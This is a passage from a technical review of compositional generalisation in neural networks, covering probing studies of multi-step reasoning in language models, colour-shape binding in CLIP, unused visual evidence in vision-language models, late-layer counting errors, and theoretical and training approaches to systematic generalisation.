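The experiments that isolate the second step's failure to use the first step's result come from small networks trained from scratch, mostly on invented symbols. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tests for the same failure in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,302 works whose authors the model can name. At the end of "was written by", the logit lens ranked the author among the ten most likely words for 78 per cent of the works. At the bridge position in "The person who wrote ... died in", the author ranked that high for at most 0.1 per cent of the works in any layer from 8 to 26. The model seems to store the author's name as a next word to output rather than as an intermediate result for further reasoning.

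Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 27 to 39 per cent when the state at that position was replaced with the one Qwen forms when reading the author's name. The form of the bridge entity therefore explains some of the failures, but far from all. A linear map between the two forms, fitted to half of the authors, did not help with the other half, so there was also no general translation between them.

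Written reasoning avoids the problems of both timing and form. Once a model has written "Zinedine's friend is Thierry", it reads "Thierry" like any other word, and its lower layers can look up the birthday as usual. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o combined the invented facts accurately when they wrote out the steps. Pan and colleagues describe attention heads that pick up earlier written results and carry them into the next step.

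Recent large models still have difficulty with multi-step questions when they cannot write out their reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tests models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with written reasoning switched off, using only facts that each model knows. The models correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-step questions from memory, and at most 12 per cent of questions with four or more steps.

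When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and among 16 misleading chains, the same models answered at least 94 per cent of questions correctly for up to three steps. One possible reason is that attention can read a fact in the prompt from any layer, whereas a memorised fact may be available only in certain layers. Even when the facts are in the prompt, combining them seems to require a large model or extensive training. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, answered only about half of the simplest two-step questions correctly when given the facts in the prompt, where guessing would score a third. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

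## Information that is encoded but does not reach the output

A linear probe can sometimes read the right answer from a network's states even when the network outputs a wrong one. This may happen because two encoders store the same information in different ways, a language model does not use what its vision component supplies, or a late layer overwrites a correct state. Most of the evidence comes from probes, which show that information is present but rarely show that it is structured.

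### Two encoders that do not match

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a caption fits an image. One encoder turns the image into a vector, another turns the caption into a vector with the same number of dimensions, and the score measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, had CLIP choose between a correct caption, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle", and the same caption with the colours swapped. On three sets of computer-generated images, it chose correctly 50 to 56 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Similar results had led other researchers to describe CLIP as a bag-of-words model, which registers the colours and objects in a scene but not which colour belongs to which object.

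The score depends on both the image vector and the caption vector, so a wrong choice does not show what caused it. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained linear probes on each kind of vector separately. One probe predicted the colour of the cube, another the colour of the sphere, and so on. On new scenes, the probes were 95 to 99 per cent accurate for images and at least 99 per cent accurate for captions.

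The image and text vectors can both encode how colours and shapes are paired while the score ignores this information. For example, suppose the first number in each vector records which colours and shapes occur. The image encoder records their pairing in the second number, and the text encoder records it in the third.

| Scene | Image vector | Caption vector |
|---|---|---|
| Orange square, blue triangle | (1, 0.5, 0) | (1, 0, 0.5) |
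| Blue square, orange triangle | (1, −0.5, 0) | (1, 0, −0.5) |

A probe trained on either the image vectors or the caption vectors can tell the two scenes apart. But if the score multiplies matching entries and adds the results, each image scores exactly 1 with both captions. Swapping the second and third entries of each caption vector raises the correct caption's score to 1.25 and lowers the wrong one's to 0.75.

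The real vectors have hundreds of entries, but they seem to be mismatched in a similar way. Koishigarina and colleagues compared the weights of the image probes with those of the caption probes. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity was 0.09 to 0.20. They suggest that CLIP's training does not require the encoders to represent pairings in the same way. During training, CLIP has to pick out each image's caption from many others, and it can usually do so from the objects and colours alone.

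### What a high probe score proves

As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders from random weights only to list the colours in a scene, a task that does not require connecting colours with objects. Probes trained on these encoders' vectors still named the colour of a given object correctly 66 per cent of the time for images and 85 per cent for captions. Probes trained on CLIP's vectors were correct at least 96 per cent of the time on the same scenes, which Koishigarina and colleagues take as confirmation that CLIP encodes the pairings.

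The comparison supports them, but it also shows that a probe score of 85 per cent would prove very little. Guessing among the eight colours would give 12 per cent, but the more relevant baseline is a probe on a vector that holds only the set of colours. In an eighth of these scenes both objects have the same colour, so the set would give the answer. In the rest the probe would have to guess between two colours, so its overall accuracy would be about 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2, or 56 per cent. The control text encoder scored far above that, so it had apparently kept information about word order that its training never required, much as Ravichander and colleagues' networks kept information about tense.

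Two further tests used scenes with more than two objects. In the first, as the number of objects rose to ten, accuracy for captions stayed above 80 per cent but accuracy for images fell from about 90 to about 60 per cent. In the second, a linear classifier had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Adding the red sphere would hardly change a list of the image's colours and shapes, yet the classifier was right more than 80 per cent of the time with up to 35 objects in the image. CLIP itself performed at chance when choosing between captions.

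### A linear map as a repair

If the two encoders store the pairings in different directions, a linear map should be able to line them up. Koishigarina and colleagues multiply every caption vector by a matrix A before comparing it with the image vector:

score = image · (A × caption).

CLIP's encoders stay unchanged and only A is trained, which has about 590,000 parameters compared with CLIP's 428 million. The training examples include captions with swapped colours, which A is trained to push away from the image. The table compares the results with those from retraining the encoders.

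| Percentage of correct choices | CLIP | With the linear map | With retrained encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 58 | 95 | 100 |
| Coloured animals, colours tied to positions | 53 | 97 | 100 |
| Coloured animals, colours independent of positions | 50 | 94 | 100 |
| Photographs, attributes of objects | 63 | 69 | 71 |
| Photographs, relations between objects | 63 | 82 | 81 |
| Photographs, word order of captions | 48 | 81 | 86 |
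| Photographs, swapped parts of captions | 62 | 74 | 75 |

A linear map can only rearrange and rescale what the caption vector already contains, so these gains confirm that the vector held much of the missing information. The map also raised the similarity between image and caption probes to between 0.65 and 0.78.

The map also helped CLIP find the right caption for a photograph among many, raising its accuracy from 30 to 41 per cent. This gain probably came from practice with that dataset's captions, because it was just as large when the training included no swapped captions. The improvement on word order did depend on the swapped captions. Without them, accuracy on word order fell to 32 per cent, lower than CLIP's accuracy without the map.

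Adding the map lowered CLIP's accuracy at naming the main object in ImageNet photographs from 56 to 46 per cent. The map did not help with spatial relations such as "left of" until Koishigarina and colleagues trained it on captions about those relations.

### Present but not systematic

In all these experiments with computer-generated images, the test scenes were new, but every pair in them had occurred in training. For example, a scene with a brown cube and a red cylinder might be missing from training, but brown cubes and red cylinders each occurred in other training scenes. Koishigarina and colleagues also tried a harder split, in which some pairs, such as "brown cube", never occurred in training. The linear map then got 1.29 per cent right, compared with 94.3 per cent when every pair had occurred. Retraining CLIP's encoders did no better, at 0.25 per cent.

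Such low scores suggest that training biased the models towards familiar pairs. Guessing would have scored 20 per cent if the test offered five captions per image, as in an example from Koishigarina and colleagues. The result does not show whether the low scores came from CLIP's vectors or from what the map learned from limited data, since a readout can learn the wrong function even from perfectly structured inputs.

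The probes cannot settle this either. Each probe is trained on only one kind of object, in every colour, so it could succeed even if CLIP had an arbitrary vector for each object-colour pair.

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) gives a more detailed picture. It finds that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object:

scene ≈ v(orange square) + v(blue triangle).

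This explains why the probes work so well, and it is a kind of structure, because each object contributes in the same way whatever else is in the scene. But it does not determine how v depends on colour and shape. If v multiplies a vector for "orange" by a vector for "square", as a tensor product representation (TPR) would, both encoders can compute matching vectors for a pair that was not in the training data. If v is a table with a separate entry for every pair, nothing makes the two encoders' vectors match for a new pair. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* reports that models can learn to bind unseen pairs, and that the models that do this use a simple multiplicative rule shared by images and text.

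### Visual evidence that a language model does not use

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Its vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, and its language model receives those vectors along with the words of the question. If the traffic light in a photograph is red and the model answers "green", either the vectors did not encode the light's colour, or they did and the model failed to use that information.

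Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, call the first case a visual-representation failure and the second a visual-utilisation failure. They estimated how common each is in two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, using about 6,000 photographs and questions about the colour, material or shape of an object. The models chose each answer from a list, such as 11 colours.

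The VELens probe applies the logit lens to the image patches that show the object. If the question is about a yellow car, VELens calculates, for each patch and layer, the proportion of the other colour words that rank below "yellow". It averages these proportions over the patches, and a simple classifier combines the averages from all layers. The patches come before the question in the input, so their vectors cannot depend on what the question asks. A second probe checks whether the model has located the car. The best version of this probe measures the model's attention to those patches when it processes the word "car". Together the two probes scored 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

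The probes found evidence for both the object and the correct answer in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's. By this estimate, most of the errors are failures to use encoded information.

VELens is a slightly stricter test than an ordinary probe because it reads every object with the same output weights, so the evidence for "yellow" must be partly shared between yellow cars and yellow walls. This still does not show that the colour contributes the same thing in both cases. The task also requires less binding than CLIP's does, because the model represents each patch with its own vector instead of fitting the whole scene into one.

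### How far the estimate could be off

The probes make mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculate bounds on the true share of utilisation failures, μ. For the lower bound they need to know how often the probes correctly find nothing when the evidence really is missing. They cannot observe this directly, so they add noise to the object in each image and use the probes' results on the noisy version instead:

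μ ≥ 1 − (share of errors with no evidence found) / (same share after adding noise).

For LLaVA, the probes found no evidence in 15.6 per cent of errors. The reported lower bound of 77.5 per cent implies that they found none in about 69.3 per cent of the noisy versions. If the probes find nothing in at least that share of the errors that truly lack evidence, those errors make up at most 0.156/0.693, or 22.5 per cent, of the total, which leaves at least 77.5 per cent in which the evidence is present. The lower bound for Qwen is 61.0 per cent.

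The upper bound comes from doing the opposite, blurring everything in the image except the object. Detection among LLaVA's errors rose only from 86.5 to 88.8 per cent, which gives an upper bound of 86.5/88.8, or about 97 per cent, too high to rule out much.

Both bounds rest on an assumption that Veikherman and colleagues call probe dominance. For the lower bound, the assumption is that the probes find nothing at least as often when evidence is truly missing as on noisy images. This seems reasonable, since people can still recognise most objects at the chosen noise level, and the model's vectors probably still contain some evidence.

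But the assumption could be wrong. A patch showing a banana might make "yellow" rank highly just because bananas are usually yellow, even if the model has not encoded this banana's colour. Noise obscures the banana as well as its colour, so tests on noisy images might underestimate how often the probes make this mistake.

The broader conclusion depends less on the assumption than the exact bounds do. Utilisation failures account for at least half of LLaVA's errors if the probes find no evidence in at least 31 per cent of the errors that truly lack it. For Qwen the minimum is 60 per cent, so the conclusion is less secure.

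### Directing attention to the object

If the model encodes the evidence but does not use it, increasing its attention to the object should help. Veikherman and colleagues multiplied the attention from every word of the question to the object's patches by about seven in every layer, before the usual rescaling. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12 per cent of the other errors. It also made 4.74 per cent of the correct answers wrong.

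The difference between 25.2 and 12 per cent suggests that the probes detect something the model can use, but about three quarters of the supposed utilisation failures remained. More attention may be the wrong remedy, or the evidence may be too weak to support an answer even when the model attends to it. The method also requires someone to mark the object's location in advance, so it can test the diagnosis but is not a practical repair.

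*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ten models shown objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. Models that wrongly answered "yellow" encoded the visual evidence as strongly as models that answered correctly. Pushing the states of early layers towards the visual evidence improved performance by at most 3.8 per cent and reduced it in some set-ups.

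### Blurring the evidence

In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) tested whether models use visual evidence. For each question, Zhang blurred the relevant part of the image and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. Across six models and three benchmarks, the change was negligible for 40 to 97 per cent of questions.

Zhang tested whether the vision encoders represented the blur, using 83 images for which the output of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had barely changed. Linear probes on the six models' vision encoders distinguished the blurred images from the originals with 72 to 79 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50 per cent. The models' most likely answer changed for only 2 to 11 per cent of the same images.

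This gap is harder to interpret than Veikherman and colleagues' estimate because Zhang's probe detects blur, not the answer to the question. A model asked whether there is a spoon in the picture may keep its answer because it can still recognise a slightly blurred spoon, or because it infers the answer from the surroundings, which stayed sharp. In one test with Qwen3-VL, the output stayed nearly unchanged for about 42 per cent of questions when only the relevant part of the image was blurred, but for only 6 per cent when the whole image was blurred.

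Zhang selected the images because Qwen3-VL's output was insensitive to the blur, so that model's figure of 2 per cent is partly a result of the selection. The other five models provide better evidence, since their answers changed for 6 to 11 per cent of the images, although the models tend to be insensitive on the same questions.

The link between insensitivity and error also varies by benchmark. On a benchmark about whether objects are present, Qwen3-VL got 10.5 per cent wrong in the fifth of questions where it was least sensitive and none wrong in the fifth where it was most sensitive. On a benchmark about basic visual features, it got 15 per cent wrong in the least sensitive fifth and 25 per cent in the most sensitive. Zhang therefore presents the measure as a useful warning sign only for certain models and tasks.

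### Structured positions, wrong coordinates

When models read scatter plots, the information inside them seems to be structured as well as present. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, asked three models for the coordinates of points such as "the red square". LLaMA-3.2's accuracy fell from 91 per cent on the simplest plots to 20 per cent on plots with many points. LLaVA-OneVision's fell from a peak of 60 per cent to 20, while InternVL3's remained nearly perfect.

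Linear probes on the vision encoders recovered the coordinates perfectly in all three models. The probes' training covered every horizontal and vertical position but not every combination, and the test used only the missing combinations. If the encoders encoded each grid point arbitrarily, the probes would have failed. The encoders therefore seem to represent the two coordinates in a regular way, but two of the models still reported them wrongly. Because each kind of object had its own probe, the test does not show that the encoders represent a red square's position in the same way as a blue circle's.

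The coordinates were harder to read in the language model than in the vision encoder. In LLaVA-OneVision, probe accuracy dropped sharply once the vectors entered the language layers and did not recover. In LLaMA-3.2, probe accuracy rose from layer to layer but never reached the level of the vision encoder. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main problem lies in passing information from the vision encoder to the language model. Veikherman and colleagues, by contrast, found that the evidence was still readable in the language model's layers.

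LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision were substantially better at answering simple questions, such as how far apart two points are, when they were given the correct coordinates as text. But on plots with 16 to 128 points, the coordinates made all three models worse at judging correlations and finding clusters, so these tasks evidently require something other than a list of exact positions.

### Is the encoded answer connected to anything?

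Two recent studies changed models' states to test whether the models use what probes can read there, and they came to different results.

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) tested four models on questions about diagrams made of nodes and edges. Where probes could read a property from a model's states, the researchers replaced those states with their average over the whole dataset. This reduced all four models' accuracy on node colour, node shape and edge colour, so the models had been using that information.

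*Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) found that when models encode an answer in their middle layers but do not give it, patching those layers does not reliably change the output. This held in all three models tested. The only component whose patching did reliably change the output was a single attention head in InternVL3, and that head did not itself carry the encoded answer.

A failed patch is consistent with the information being unused, since editing something that no later layer reads should have no effect. But it weakens the claim that the model "has" the answer and merely does not output it. If no later layer can read the encoded answer, the encoding may be a by-product of other processing, and better use of existing evidence would require new connections as well as more attention. The result covers only whole layers and single heads, so a finer-grained method might still find a connection.

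### A late layer that writes the wrong number

In the remaining type of failure, later layers replace the right answer. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small language models to count the word "apple" in a list that repeats it ten times. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

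Linear probes could still read the count almost perfectly from the states of all three failing models, including at the layers where the wrong answer appeared. Venkatesh used the logit lens to trace that answer to an MLP, the part of each transformer layer that processes every position separately. In Llama-3.2-1B, the most likely number was 12 before the MLP in layer 14 and 8 after it. An MLP also determined the wrong answer in the other two models, and all three MLPs were 85 to 93 per cent of the way through the network.

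Venkatesh describes the MLP as overwriting a correctly encoded count, but this is only partly accurate for Llama-3.2-1B. The state that enters layer 14 gives 12 as the most likely number for every list of 8 to 15 words, so the MLP replaces one fixed wrong number with another. A trained probe can recover the correct count, but the output layer would not produce it. In this respect, the failure resembles cases in which an intermediate result is encoded in an unusable form.

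If the MLP were the only obstacle, removing it should bring back the right answer. Venkatesh tested this by setting the MLP's output to zero. For Llama-3.2-3B, Venkatesh also replaced the output with its average over lists of different words.

| Words in the list | Llama 1B, unchanged | Llama 1B, MLP set to zero | Llama 3B, MLP set to zero | Llama 3B, MLP set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
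| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the 1B model, removing the MLP produced no correct answers and made the one previously correct answer wrong. In the 3B model, using the average output produced three correct answers and three that were off by one. The 3B result is much better evidence that a usable count reaches the late layers and that the MLP interferes with it.

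The interference depends on the format of the list. Llama-3.2-3B counted ten words correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them, and the MLP then favoured the right answer instead of the wrong one. Separators did not help the 1B model, but it counted ten repetitions of the digit 1 or 0 correctly. Venkatesh concludes that the models have learned to associate a run of repeated words with a particular number.

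*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) finds a similar pattern when models count the letters in a word. Probes can read the correct count, but the last two layers make the model less likely to give it as the answer, and the final MLP causes most of this effect.

Venkatesh's evidence is narrow. The largest model has 7 billion parameters, and most of the analysis uses a single prompt for each condition. Each probe for repeated words was trained and tested on just 13 prompts, which differ only in whether "apple" occurs from 3 to 15 times. Prompt length therefore rises with the count, so a probe that detected only length would score just as well. One of the Qwen models that counted ten apples correctly still answered 10, the length of the list, when one of the ten words was "banana". Probing lists of constant length that mix the two words in different proportions would show whether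 the models encode a count of apples.

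## When structure does bring reliable generalisation

Some networks handle new combinations reliably. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, Li (2025) proves that correct answers in training guarantee correct answers on new combinations if and only if the network meets two requirements. Li also checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking program.

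- **Matching structure.** The network computes in the same steps as some correct procedure for the task, and each of its parts takes the same inputs as the matching step.
- **No ambiguity and no excess.** On the training data, the states of each part correspond one to one to the intermediate results of the matching step. One state never stands for two results, and one result never has two states.

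Every step of the procedure must also have received its test inputs during training, so that only the overall combination is new.

### Eight inputs, six of them in training

Li illustrates the theorem with inputs of three binary digits. The answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. A correct procedure compares the first two digits, giving 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then compares that result with the third digit in the same way.

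| Digits | Do the first two differ? | Answer | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | training |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 | training |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 | training |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | training |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | test |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 | training |
| 1 1 0 | 0 | 0 | test |
| 1 1 1 | 0 | 1 | training |

Suppose a network turns the first two digits into a state and then combines that state with the third digit. The state for "0 0" must differ from the state for "0 1", because their answers differ when the third digit is 0, and from the state for "1 0", because their answers differ when the third digit is 1. If the network has only two states, "1 0" must share one with "0 1", and by similar reasoning "1 1" must share the other with "0 0". Training has taught the network to answer 1 when a 0 follows the state for "0 1", so it also answers 1 for the new input 1 0 0, which is correct. If "1 0" had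 a third state of its own, nothing in training would determine the answer when a 0 follows it.

Li kept the number of states low by adding noise to them and penalising large values. In 25 training runs, the network always got both test inputs right. Without the noise and the penalty, it always got both wrong, and so did a network that took in all three digits at once.

The network also failed when Li removed 0 0 1 and 0 1 1 from the training data. In the four remaining examples, the answer equals the second digit, so a network can fit the training data by copying that digit. Copying it gives the wrong answer for both test inputs.

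### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the network already handles new examples of familiar combinations. It also treats two states as equal if they are close enough for later parts of the network to respond to them in the same way, so it does not address imprecise structure.

The "only if" half needs the stronger assumption that a network provably generalises only if each of its parts received its test inputs during training, or if some equivalent condition holds. Once Li assumes this, the network's own computation counts as a correct procedure, and the two requirements follow almost immediately because the computation matches itself. The "equivalent condition" is also broad enough for Li to include linear models. The form of a linear readout, rather than its training data, lets it correctly add two values that never appeared together in training.

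A network that does not meet the requirements may still succeed, but success is not guaranteed. As Li points out, it could start with exactly the right weights by luck.

A more serious limitation is that researchers must know a correct procedure for the task. Nobody can list the steps for answering arbitrary questions about a novel, so nobody can check whether a language model follows them. Failing to find a match would also be inconclusive, because the model might follow a correct procedure that no researcher has thought of. Li accepts that this prior knowledge is necessary, but sees that as a fact about compositional generalisation, not a weakness of the theory.

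The theorem still helps describe known failures. The transformers that answered two-step questions had more states than they needed. "Thierry" could have one state when reached through one fact and a different state when reached through another, and the next step could not always use both. CLIP has a similar excess, because it encodes a colour-shape pairing one way in images and in an unrelated way in captions.

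### Compositionality as compression

Li's requirements apply to the whole computation. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, look only at the representation and expect more compositional representations to generalise better. They define compositionality as a ratio:

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W).

Z is the set of vectors that a network produces for many inputs, and K(Z) is the length of the shortest program that outputs them (their Kolmogorov complexity). Elmoznino and colleagues assume that this program describes each vector by a string of symbols, which they call a sentence, and then converts the sentences into vectors. W is the set of sentences. K(Z | W) is the length of the program when it receives the sentences as input, and so needs only the conversion rule and corrections for any errors.

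For example, suppose 10,000 vectors each stand for a random sentence of three words from a vocabulary of ten. Writing down the sentences takes about 100,000 bits. Each vector takes 300 bits, or 100 per word. If the vectors are arbitrary, the conversion rule is a table with 1,000 entries of 300 bits, and C is (100,000 + 300,000)/300,000, or about 1.3. If each vector is three word vectors placed end to end, the rule needs only ten entries of 100 bits, and C is about 101. Both figures leave out the few lines of code that use the table. *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) makes a similar point, that any compositional mapping is much simpler in this sense than a typical arbitrary one.

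Elmoznino and colleagues expect a high C to help generalisation because a simple rule should also assign meaningful vectors to new sentences, and later parts of the network "should be able to leverage" those vectors. They call this a hypothesis and say they did not try to establish a formal link.

The doubtful step is from a meaningful vector to a correct output. C depends only on the vectors, so it is the same whatever decoder reads them. In the earlier example of the list "A B B", one readout of a well-formed state gave the right letter and another gave the wrong one, but C would be the same for both. Representations with a high C may still usually make generalisation easier, but only experiments can show this.

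### Languages that networks invent

Experiments on emergent languages come close to a direct test. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) describes a set-up in which one network receives an object and sends a message made of symbols. A second network receives only the message and must reconstruct the object or produce some other output. The message is the representation and the second network is the decoder. The two networks develop their language during training.

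*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) compared three measures of compositionality with accuracy on new objects in 141 versions of such a game. At least one measure correlated significantly with accuracy (p < 0.01) in only four versions. Chance alone would produce about one to four such results.

One of the measures is whether each position in the message stands for a single attribute of the object. In a game with two attributes, languages that were over 98 per cent accurate on new objects scored from 0.02 to 0.72 on this measure. However, languages with high scores did generalise well, so this form of compositionality seems to be sufficient for generalisation but not necessary.

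In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) found that non-compositional languages can generalise as well as compositional ones or better, depending on the task. This could happen, for instance, if the second network only had to report whether two attributes match. A message that means "match" would then be ideal, even though it names neither attribute.

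A language could score low and still have structure, because the measures detect only particular kinds of regularity and the language may be organised in another way. Similarly, a failed fit with DISCOVER rules out only the role schemes that the researchers tried.

### More data or more varied data

In image classifiers, structure and generalisation go together much more closely. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reports experiments on networks trained to name two properties of an image, such as its colour and shape. The researchers varied how many of the possible combinations occurred in training and measured how well each image's vector matched the sum of one vector per property (R², where 1 is a perfect match). They also trained linear probes on all combinations, including those missing from the network's training.

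| Combinations in training | Probe accuracy | Structure | Network's accuracy on missing combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Properties entangled | About chance |
| 25–75% | About 100% | Additive structure begins to appear | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | About 100% | Strongly additive (R² above 0.8) | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle row, the probes read both properties perfectly, yet the network gets 20 to 40 per cent of the missing combinations wrong. This is further evidence that readable information is not enough for reliable generalisation. Unlike McCoy and colleagues' test with withheld pairs, the measurements also cover combinations that the network had never seen, so they show whether the structure extends to new cases.

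They do not show that the structure causes the improvement, because more varied training might produce both separately. But Uselis and colleagues explain why additive structure would help. Suppose that training contains red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, but no red triangles. If the vectors are exactly additive, then

red circle + blue triangle − blue circle = red triangle.

A linear classifier provably needs only two combinations for each colour and each shape to get all the others right, provided that the vectors for the properties are sufficiently independent of one another. With two combinations per value, no large pretrained model was perfect, though CLIP or DINOv2 named some properties with over 90 per cent accuracy.

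Using four times as many images of the same combinations hardly helped, and accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80 per cent on missing combinations. This test was particularly hard because each of three values was paired with only one other value. If every red object is a square and every square is red, no number of images can show whether the label "red" refers to the colour or the shape.

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) increased the number of different combinations, not the number of examples of each. Their result therefore agrees with the previous one, although they seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that more data and larger networks are enough.

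Redhardt and colleagues build tasks by combining up to three of 16 modules, each of which is a set of weights for a small network. The network being trained receives an input and a description of the task, and has to reproduce the output of the combined modules. Ordinary feedforward networks succeeded on held-out tasks once they were large enough and had enough training tasks, and the number of tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible ones. This does not extend to tasks that use a module never seen in training. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate all such tasks with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules, although this does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

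The task descriptions did not have to be structured for the network to generalise. In one version, the description was a set of worked examples, from which a linear readout could not recover the modules (R² of −0.23, worse than always guessing the average). The trained network evidently extracted the modules from these examples, since a linear readout could recover the modules from its third layer (0.90) and the network did well on held-out tasks (0.97).

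Across six kinds of description, scores ranged from 0.90 to 0.99 for recovering the modules and from 0.95 to 1.00 for generalisation. Since all six networks generalised, we cannot tell from this comparison whether a network with unreadable modules would have failed. Redhardt and colleagues provide better evidence on that point from image generators, where they report that this kind of readability correlates with failures to combine known concepts.

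### Structure in the processing

Researchers can also build the structure in, as forced rendering did for the spots. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* builds structure into both the state and the operations on it. Each object is a tensor product representation (TPR) with roles such as colour and shape. Given the query "colour: yellow", the attention layer weights each stored object by how closely its colour matches yellow. It then unbinds another role, such as shape, from the weighted sum. If the only yellow object is a triangle, this gives "triangle". Finally, the layer transforms the result with a learned matrix and binds it to a new role.

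In the test task, the layer receives two objects and the name of one property, and has to replace that property of the first object with that of the second. For a blue square and a red circle, with "colour" as the property, the answer is a red square:

red square = blue square − blue⊗colour + red⊗colour.

This is the same operation as constituent surgery, but the network performs it itself. The training data left out red squares, squares on one side of the image, or large objects on that side. In separate tests, the missing combination appeared in the first object, in the second, or only in the correct answer.

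In all these tests, one layer of TPR-attention had a lower average loss (a measure of error) over five training runs than one layer of ordinary attention or a small residual network. The results are loss curves, which don't show how often its answers were correct.

The advantage is unsurprising because the designers supplied most of the solution. The layer received the true properties instead of images, the role vectors did not overlap, and the designers adapted the queries to the task. With these inputs, replacing a colour is the same operation whether or not the result is familiar. In Li's terms, the designers knew a correct procedure and gave the network a matching structure.

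Another version of the test added a component that mixed two properties, such as shape and colour. This made the test harder because the mixture for a red square had never occurred in training. TPR-attention again did better than the alternatives, but it is not yet known whether the advantage holds in networks with several layers or with images as input.

### Training for systematic behaviour

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept a standard transformer and changed only its training. In their method, meta-learning for compositionality, every training example is a small language lesson. The lesson gives the network some invented words and phrases with their meanings, such as "dax" for a red circle and "dax blicket" for three red circles, and then a new phrase to interpret. The new phrase typically combines other words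 with one that the lesson showed only on its own, much like "jump" in SCAN. The words and rules change between lessons, so memorising them does not help.

Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of lesson to 25 people, who studied 14 examples and answered 10 queries. They answered 80.7 per cent correctly, while the most systematic of the trained networks answered all of them correctly. A version of the method also reduced errors to below 1 per cent on the parts of SCAN and COGS that test new uses of words. Lake and Baroni did not focus on the parts that test new sentence structures.

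Goodale and Mascarenhas, whose reply found that the network failed on many random queries, also show that a small change to a query can cause a failure. In one grammar, "x surround y" means x y x, "x after y" puts the meaning of y first, and "thrice" repeats a colour three times. If the lesson shows "blue" only on its own, "red surround blue after blue thrice" should give blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network had learned the nearly identical query with "blue" in all three places. Across the 4,320 assignments of words to meanings that they tried, it gave the expected answer to the query with "red" for 46 per cent, or 70 per cent if another defensible reading also counts.

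Accuracy also depended on details that should not matter. It was 62 per cent when the lesson showed green only on its own, but 16 per cent when that colour was yellow. Shuffling the examples, as Lake had suggested, raised overall accuracy from 46 to 64 per cent. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained the network without any rules that produce four circles, it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though its training had included shorter and longer outputs.

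In defence of the method, people also make mistakes, and nobody has tested them on the new queries. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge this but strongly suspect that people would do better. That seems likely when the task is to repeat a colour four times, but less certain for the longer queries. "Human-like" is also a weaker claim than "perfectly systematic", and the new failures are mainly evidence against the stronger claim.

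*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) points out that a training method that reliably produced successful networks would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism, though a single such network would not refute them. The paper reports that the training method it examines still fails on several examples.

The experiments with repetition also show that good behaviour can reveal little about internal structure. The network's success within the practised range of two to eight circles looked like evidence of a general rule for repeating. But it failed at one and nine repetitions, and at four when Goodale and Mascarenhas left that length out, which suggests that it had instead learned something specific to each length. More queries within the practised range could not have revealed the difference, but interventions on the network's states might. If the network represents "repeat" and the number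 separately, researchers should be able to replace the number in one rule with the number from another and get the corresponding output.
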